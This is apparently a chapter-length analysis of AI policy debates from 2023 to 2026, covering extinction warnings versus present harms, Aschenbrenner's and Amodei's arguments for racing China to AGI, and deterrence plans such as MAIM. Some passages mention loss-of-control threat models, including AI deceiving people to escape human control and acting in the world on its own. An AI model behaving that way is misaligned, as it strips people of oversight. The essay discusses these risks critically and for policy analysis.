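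Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace much of the quarrel to one factual disagreement. People who worry about extinction expect that somebody will eventually build AI that nobody can control, while most of their critics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard almost any attention to it as waste, while someone who thinks it is high may see work on biased algorithms as futile when a much larger disaster is coming. Yet both groups want stronger regulation and think that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously.

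### Andreessen's case against both

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) rejected both positions. He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considers enemies. His venture capital firm invests in AI companies.

Andreessen argues that lasting growth has to come from technology, because the only other sources are population, which is shrinking in rich countries, and natural resources, which are limited. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war, and calls the deaths that would result from slowing it down "a form of murder". He answers the complaint that technology enriches a few by citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. That figure is an average over past inventions and may not hold where a handful of companies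 supply the whole market.

Andreessen's argument about lives leaves out the lives that a pause might save. Suppose AI would save a million people a year, an invented figure. A six-month pause would lead to 500,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. It would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by more than 1 in 16,000 (500,000 ÷ 8 billion). He therefore has to show that the danger is close to zero or that a pause would not reduce it, and he does neither. But nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 16,000 for an unprecedented event, and the same calculation could justify delaying any technology that someone imagines ending the world.

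### What governments took up

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. Their joint account of the meeting mentioned existential threats, six days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Sunak quoted that statement in a speech on 26 October, and the following week he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, for which his government had prepared its own scenarios.

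The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that bias, privacy and fairness needed attention, and singled out the most capable models, which they thought could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction or accept any binding duty. The summit's programme emphasised long-range risk more than the declaration did. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with AI's effects on society. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and job losses. On the second day, the EU, ten companies and ten countries, but not China, backed the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023),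 a statement on cooperation in testing new models.

The governments at Bletchley warned in their declaration of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the EU's legislators used the same phrase in recital 110 of the AI Act, which they adopted in 2024. This is good evidence that officials took up the vocabulary of people who fear a loss of control.

There is also some evidence that the warnings changed a government decision. In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce, mainly to build national capability in AI and encourage its safe use. By September its staff were concentrating on the dangers of the most advanced models, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The change came after the letter, the meeting with the company heads and the statement, so it is hard to say which of them mattered most. The argument about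 extinction probably influenced the decision, but Sunak could have heard it from the executives without reading either text.

Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) two days before the summit. Its opening section listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. The order required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Its definition of the models of most concern included the ability to escape human control through deception. The order also directed agencies to act on discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and to protect workers, patients and personal data.

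The order gave present harms more space, but the reporting duty was one of its few direct demands on AI companies. Most of its other provisions told agencies to study a problem, issue guidance or change their own practices. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, including the parts that addressed each group of campaigners' concerns. He also told officials to review everything the government had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

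### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about harms that already exist. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present dangers and a third about benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers took all the items from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups.

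In the first study, participants rated how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure "capability". They realised that it might confuse how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred. The third study included all three measures. The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. The adjusted P-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

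| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
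| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, in the first study, more worried about present harms too. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm and more likely to cause it, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

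The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. It did not recur in the third study, but half of the second study's participants were British and all of the third's were American, so there may still be an effect among British readers. A small distraction effect among Americans is also possible, since the third study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. The participants had already lived through a year of news about extinction before the first experiment, so the control group had also been exposed to the message, and the experiments measure only the effect of five more headlines.

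The bigger limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public think just after reading the news, whereas Bryson, Hanna and Bender were worried about regulators. The results cannot show how officials divide their time, which research a ministry funds, or which clauses end up in a law.

A test of campaign messages suggests the same about the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked fourth even among people aged 18 to 24, who favored it more than most groups did.

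This method only ranks the messages, so the one ranked last may still move many people. Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a member of Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement of May 2023 and hardly changed during the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. A present harm seems to have drawn the public towards regulation after two years of extinction warnings had failed to.

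But a message can persuade officials even if it has little effect on the public. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when voters care little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide it. Over the past decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and people from the groups they funded found work in AI laboratories, think tanks and the federal government. Opinion experiments would not detect any distraction from present harms that happened this way.

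Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that it did happen. He recalls that von der Leyen, in her September 2023 speech, followed the extinction warning with praise for the companies' voluntary rules, and that within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act. He offers no evidence that the warning led her to do so. Another explanation is that France and Germany feared strict rules would hurt their own AI companies. The Act that legislators adopted bans social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, regulates AI used in hiring, and adds duties for the most capable general models.

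Kayser-Bril also contrasts the warnings of 2023 with earlier government documents, in which "AI risks" meant proven ones. But American officials had already considered the more distant danger. A White House report of 2016 discussed superintelligence and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. Sætra and Danaher point out that the National Intelligence Council listed "runaway AI" among existential risks in 2021.

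Funding and legislation show no sudden loss of interest in present harms either. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. Present harms might still have received more money and attention without the warnings. But Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about both policy and public opinion. He thought the two groups had often benefited from each other's work, beginning with Biden's order. The programme at Bletchley is the best evidence that the warnings did distract from present harms.

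## Developers' essays of 2024 and the case for reaching AGI before China

The extinction warnings of 2023 left open what a government should do if it believed them but expected its rivals to keep developing AI. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, both from the AI industry, proposed that democracies should build the most powerful AI first and use their lead to set terms for everyone else. Aschenbrenner had worked on a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI smarter than people. The company fired him that April over an alleged leak, but he disputed its account. Amodei ran Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

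Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June, made five claims that build on one another:

1. Developers will have about 100,000 times as much "effective compute" at the end of 2027 as they had for GPT-4, which could well be enough for AGI.
2. AGI will automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less.
3. This will produce superintelligence by about 2030.
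4. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence, and perhaps of only a few months, will bring complete military dominance.
5. Once Washington understands this, it will take charge of AGI development, by 2027 or 2028.

*Summary of Situational Awareness* notes that Aschenbrenner gave no probabilities for these claims. Readers therefore cannot tell how much his confidence fell from one claim to the next.

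### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is a factor of about 3.2. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimates that each of the two grows by half an order of magnitude a year. Over four years each therefore grows by two orders of magnitude, or 100 times, and together they give:

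100 × 100 = 10,000

His best guess was that effective compute would grow 100,000-fold, ten times more than the trend implied. He thought developers would very likely increase computing power 100-fold by the end of 2027, and that nearly 1,000-fold was plausible if somebody built a data centre costing more than $100 billion. He expected algorithms to add a gain of between 10 and 1,000 times, most likely 100. Reaching 100,000 would therefore require computing power or algorithms, or both, to improve faster than their trend. He expected developers to repeat the jump from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, when he estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. The trend alone would add four.

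The growth in computing power is the best-measured part of the argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-2. The best data on algorithmic progress come from image recognition, where the computation needed to reach a given accuracy fell by about a factor of three each year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, but with wider error bars, and the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.

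Aschenbrenner adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which he calls the hardest to quantify. It covers changes that let people get more out of a model, such as having it work through a problem in steps or giving it a web browser.

The step from effective compute to AGI is conjecture. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size would lead to something like an expert with a PhD. He admitted that such comparisons are flawed. No scale exists on which the distance from preschooler to student equals the distance from student to expert, and a straight line on a graph of computing power cannot provide one. He also saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall as developers ran out of text to train on. That summer, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim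 of imminent AGI relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

### From automated research to military dominance

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the computers of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. He expects research to go ten times faster rather than a million times, because experiments need computing power, which would still be scarce. Algorithms would then improve by about five orders of magnitude in a year instead of half an order.

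Even a tenfold gain is possible only if experiments take up no more than a tenth of research time today, unless AI also cuts the time spent on them. Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would choose their experiments better, test ideas on small models and make fewer mistakes. He thinks that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten, but his evidence is that colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him.

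He also reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if extra researchers are so valuable. If the reason is that academics lack the companies' computers, then computing power is the constraint, and automated researchers would be short of it too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* takes up the same question and treats better software on existing chips as the fastest route to progress, because it requires no wait for new factories.

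*The Free World Must Prevail* begins its military argument with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If technology advanced ten times as fast as before, a lead of two or three years would equal the gap of 1991, but a lead of one year would equal only ten years of progress at the old pace. His suggestion that a few months might be enough therefore needs a different argument, that those months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far above that level, which no past war can test.

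Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that a superintelligence could use better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missile launchers, and vast numbers of cheap interceptors to shoot down missiles. Nobody has built any of this at the scale he describes.

He did not think the American lead was safe. China could already make chips good enough for AI, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Above all, he thought Chinese spies could easily steal what American laboratories knew, and he wanted the laboratories to have much tighter security within a year or two.

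### A government project

Aschenbrenner calls the last step *The Project*. He expects officials to become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and ask whether the United States needs "an AGI Manhattan Project". The leading laboratories would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join under a pact like the secret agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt to pool work on the atomic bomb.

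He says his main claim is descriptive, that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. But he also calls it the only sane option, and an official who believes the project is inevitable has little reason to ask whether it is wise.

His best argument for it is that the head of a company with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather trust the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders. Yet when he writes about China, he warns that a ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers would not need to fear a coup or a revolt. If the American government had such soldiers, a general's refusal would not stop an illegal order, so the future he predicts would remove one of the safeguards he relies on. He does propose that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

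### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AI capabilities have held up well so far. He expected models to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and they have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. He guessed that a modest amount of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, might teach models to think about a problem for much longer. OpenAI released o1, which was trained in roughly this way, three months after his essay. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research, but they have not replaced the researchers, which he forecast for the end of 2027, a year from now.

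This record supports his conclusions about capability more than his method. Much of the progress came from longer reasoning and from tools, whose contribution he could not quantify, so AI might have reached the abilities he predicted even if effective compute had grown much less than he thought.

The later steps are still untested. AI has begun to speed up AI research, but nobody has reported a tenfold gain, and no country has superintelligence to use in war. Companies still build the leading American models, though his prediction of a government project by 2028 could still come true.

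### Amodei's entente

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The essay mostly describes what could go right, such as the defeat of most diseases and rapid growth in poor countries. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He kept that definition in his 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought such AI could come as early as 2026 and might achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

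Amodei doubted that AI would favour democracy without help, so he proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead by securing its own supplies, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the rest of the plan, in which the coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and share the benefits of AI with states that supported its strategy (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be isolated and better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, an "eternal 1991". Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* reads this as perhaps securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

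Both men propose offering other states a share of AI's benefits if they stop competing, and both compare the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner would promise China not to interfere in its affairs, which would matter a great deal to Beijing. Amodei instead wants the coalition to promote democracy and hopes AI can help people get around censorship, so the Communist Party would be accepting help from a coalition that hoped to end its rule.

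Even Aschenbrenner's gentler terms are hard for a rival to trust. He would have the United States make the offer once it was clearly going to win, when China could do nothing if Washington broke its word. A government that foresees this has a reason to keep racing, or to sabotage the leader, while it still can. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes.

### Whether the winner stays in control

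Both plans depend on the winner staying in control of what it builds. Aschenbrenner calls this an unsolved but solvable technical problem and says failure could be catastrophic. He argues for a lead partly on safety grounds. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems and still be 18 months ahead, while a country two months ahead could not stop without risking its lead.

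The lead makes a pause possible, but he also thinks a few months could decide who dominates the world. A president who believed that would be reluctant to give up six months because of ambiguous test results, particularly if spies might already have copied the model.

Suppose, using invented figures, that racing lowers the chance of a Chinese victory from 50% to 20% and raises the chance that everyone loses control from 10% to 25%. Racing then cuts the first risk by 30 percentage points and adds 15 to the second, so it is worthwhile only if losing control is less than twice as bad as a Chinese victory. Aschenbrenner would dispute the second pair of figures, because he thinks a lead makes loss of control less likely. He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence could never be removed, which makes the two harms closer in severity. Anyone who expects an uncontrolled superintelligence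 to kill everybody will conclude from the same calculation that racing is not worthwhile, unless they think it adds almost nothing to the risk of losing control.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejected the entente soon after Amodei proposed it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He argues that it hardly matters which country builds a superintelligence if nobody can control it.

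AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to keep a lead large enough to spread its values unchallenged for long. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which each side sees the other's defensive measures as preparation for attack and responds in kind. Amodei could answer that an authoritarian rival may race whatever democracies do, but that depends on what China is trying to build. Neither he nor Aschenbrenner offered much evidence that China was already trying to build AGI, and Aschenbrenner wrote that Beijing had yet to wake up to it.

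### What reached Washington

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour a race seldom use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". In the passages it compares, Amodei writes of military superiority and Aschenbrenner of a decisive economic and military advantage. Officials could therefore adopt Bostrom's idea without using his term, which makes the idea's spread harder to trace.

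Ivanka Trump, whose father was then running for president, recommended Aschenbrenner's essay on social media in September 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might run a superintelligence programme, links to both her post and the essay. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching* says the essay gained traction with policymakers in Washington, but does not identify any decision it changed.

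On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. In the first, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI companies and wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority.

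The commission offered little evidence that such a race was under way. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's statement that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, but this was a judgement about emerging technologies in general. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. This is a reason to invest in AI, but it does not show that China had an AGI programme or that a single crash project was the best response.

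The proposal closely resembles Aschenbrenner's project and came five months after his essay, but Sam Altman had already used the Manhattan Project comparison in 2017. Without testimony from a commissioner or an earlier draft, the resemblance is weak evidence that the essay prompted the recommendation. Congress did not quickly take up the proposal, and in July 2025 *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) still treated a government project as hypothetical and described AI development as mainly private, with minimal oversight.

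By January 2025, departing Biden officials were talking about AI in similar terms. In his farewell address on 15 January, Biden called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time and said that America, not China, must lead its development. Three days later, Axios published an interview in which Jake Sullivan warned that the next few years could decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. He thought the government would need a new relationship with companies that held so much power, but he did not say whether that meant regulation and some public support or something more ambitious. He did not call for a government takeover.

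Washington was moving in this direction well before the essays. In 2022 Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, and Aschenbrenner praised that year's chip controls as a sign that the government was starting to act. In October 2023, about seven months before *Situational Awareness* appeared, Biden ordered officials in Executive Order 14110 to draft a national security memorandum. He signed it a year later, directing agencies to preserve the American lead in AI and make more use of the most capable models. In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI with its allies. Its four co-authors included Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, who had both served on the commission on AI that reported in 2021.

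The reason officials gave in public did change. In 2022 Sullivan spoke of military modernisation, and by 2025 he was speaking of catastrophe and a contest over AI itself. The essays may have made such talk more respectable, but so did two years of rapid progress that officials could see for themselves. The evidence shows that people close to power read and recommended Aschenbrenner's essay, but not that it changed a government decision.

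### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner also bet on his forecast. In 2024 he founded an investment fund, likewise called Situational Awareness, on the premise that AI would drive market returns for the next decade. In the CNN report *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, Buchwald (2026) writes that the fund grew from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions in about two years, partly with borrowed money. When AI stocks fell in July 2026, the fund had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to a larger rival, Citadel, at a steep discount.

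Reports of the loss differ. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* says the fund lost about 67% in July but was still up about 80% for the year. CTech, citing Reuters, applies the 67% only to a $16 billion portfolio of public shares. The fund had reported a 439% gain for the first half of the year. A 67% loss after that would leave it up about 78%, close to NDTV's figure, so the 67% probably describes the whole fund. By August, Aschenbrenner had returned with a $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026).

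Aschenbrenner's financial stake in AI was public by June 2024, when Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) introduced him as the founder of an AGI investment firm. This stake is a good reason to check his claims about chips, power and data centres, since the fund stood to gain if other investors believed them. It is a weaker reason to distrust his call for a government project, because such a project might have hurt the AI companies he invested in. One of these was Anthropic. Its head, Amodei, also has an interest in the chip controls he recommends, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

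None of this makes the arguments wrong, and Epoch AI's estimates of computing power are just as sound whoever quotes them. Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner said he had put almost all his own money into the fund, which suggests that he believed what he wrote. Such belief can also help a forecast come true. Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old’s $1.5 billion hedge fund* (2025) describes billions of dollars being invested in chips and data centres on the conviction that AGI is imminent, and this investment pays for the growth in computing power that Aschenbrenner had predicted.

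Aschenbrenner's losses are also poor evidence against his thesis, because borrowing can ruin an investor whose forecast is right. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the construction boom he predicted is happening, and that borrowing forced him to sell just before some of the shares recovered. An investor who borrows two dollars for every dollar of their own loses everything when prices fall by a third, even if prices later double. His earlier profits were also poor evidence for AGI by 2027, since chip stocks can rise for years without anyone building AGI.

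## Deterrence plans and official scenario exercises, 2023 to 2025

Aschenbrenner expected that a close race to superintelligence would give countries strong reasons to strike first, but he was advising the country he expected to win. In early 2025, strategists began to ask what a government would do if its rival was about to take a clear lead.

Much of this work came from RAND, where Herman Kahn had written his nuclear scenarios. Jason Matheny, who had worked in the White House while officials there prepared the chip controls, became RAND's president in 2022. Open Philanthropy and other donors concerned with catastrophic risk help pay for its research on AGI. RAND says on its page *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* that donors have no influence over its findings.

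### From safety to security

Governments were changing their vocabulary at about the same time. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. About sixty countries, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

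On 14 February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. People worried about bias lost the most from the change. The institute had been testing models for dangerous capabilities since 2023, so the new name mostly described its existing work. It also kept studying loss of control, and in July it launched a fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. In June the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

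### RAND's five problems

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 March, Jim Mitre of RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million first-rate programmers. Mitre drew the testimony from a paper he had written with Joel Predd in February. It listed five ways in which AGI could endanger national security:

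1. It might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that cripples an enemy's defences.
2. It might shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it, for example by favouring those who search over those who hide.
3. It might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might escape its makers and act in the world on its own account.
5. The race to build it might cause a war, whether or not anybody succeeds.

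The list combines the race narrative, fear of misuse and fear of losing control. It leaves out the risk that a government or company turns AGI on its own citizens, although Aschenbrenner's best argument for a government project had been the danger of a company overthrowing the state. Mitre wanted officials to learn what the technology could do, experiment with military uses and write contingency plans, including one for a loss of control and one for China getting ahead.

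### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could safely let the other build a superintelligence alone, because a rival that controlled it could develop weapons that nullify nuclear deterrence, and a rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either danger would give a threatened government a reason to sabotage the project.

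They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The two work differently. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it attacks before the rival has finished. The attacks form a ladder:

1. covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run
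2. open cyberattacks
3. physical strikes on data centres
4. wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI

A rival can back down at each stage of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such attacks are feasible because the best models need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping AI projects vulnerable to attack. States would tell each other what they would attack, put data centres far from cities, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout.

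Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether the plan is a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of the plan replied under their article that it is both, since AI projects are vulnerable now and states should keep them vulnerable as the technology changes.

An example with invented figures shows why a government might sabotage a rival. Suppose the government thinks the rival has a 60% chance of dominating it through superintelligence, and it rates the harm of domination at 100. The expected harm of waiting is then 60. Sabotage that halves the chance of domination reduces this to 30, but the rival may retaliate. If retaliation adds an expected harm of 20, the total is 50 and sabotage is the better choice. If it adds 40, the total is 70 and waiting is better. The table shows two other changes to the first case.

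| Situation | Cost of waiting | Cost of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage halves the chance; retaliation costs 20 | 60 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Retaliation costs 40 | 60 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Sabotage cuts the chance only from 60% to 45% | 60 | 45 + 20 = 65 |
| The rival's chance is really 30% | 30 | 15 + 20 = 35 |

The 60% can include the chance that the rival loses control, if the government thinks that would be equally bad. Sabotage is worthwhile only in the first case, so the plan's critics need to change just one of the figures.

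### Red lines and detection

A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows roughly what would trigger it. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", when thousands of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out the objection that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, because the rival may by then be close to having a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. A rival can also approach the line in steps so small that none justifies an attack. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, and a foreign government would have to judge from outside when AI was doing all of it.

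Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasters expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a vague threat against automated research leaves much more room for error, because research becomes automated gradually, inside a company's offices, while everyone would notice a national blackout.

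Even when the line is clear, it is hard to detect whether a rival has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. It is just as easy to miss a project that leads because of better algorithms, since counting chips and data centres would not reveal it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

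If retaliation is set at 20 in the example, a strike makes sense only if the rival's chance of dominance is above 40%. A government that believes the figure is 60% when it is 30% will start a conflict it should have avoided. No intelligence service can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. Each side may also strike early because it expects the other to.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and needs a believable threat to get inspections. Spies could fill the gap for a while, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often copy it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. That is true, but poor visibility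 is a bigger problem for a plan that relies on attacking at the right moment.

### Retaliation and delay

Wildeford and Delaney worry most that the victim of sabotage would retaliate. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be more provocative. China's leaders might decide to risk domination rather than nuclear war, as in the case where the harm from retaliation is set at 40. Washington could encourage that choice by threatening massive retaliation and moving its data centres underground. Wildeford and Delaney consider this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements.

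Critics also object that under MAIM, nobody may know who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. Anonymity makes sabotage less risky by making retaliation less likely, but it also undermines escalating warnings, which work only if the target knows who is sending them. A victim might also blame the wrong country.

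Sabotage may only delay a rival's AI project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can go back to the last good one. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI's analyst also reports that in tabletop exercises, including the one behind the AI 2027 scenario, American and Chinese players often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them. These were a few games with invented rules, so they are weak evidence about real attacks. If real sabotage has similar effects, though, it would cut the rival's chance by less than half, and in the example a cut from 60% to 45% is too small to be worth the retaliation.

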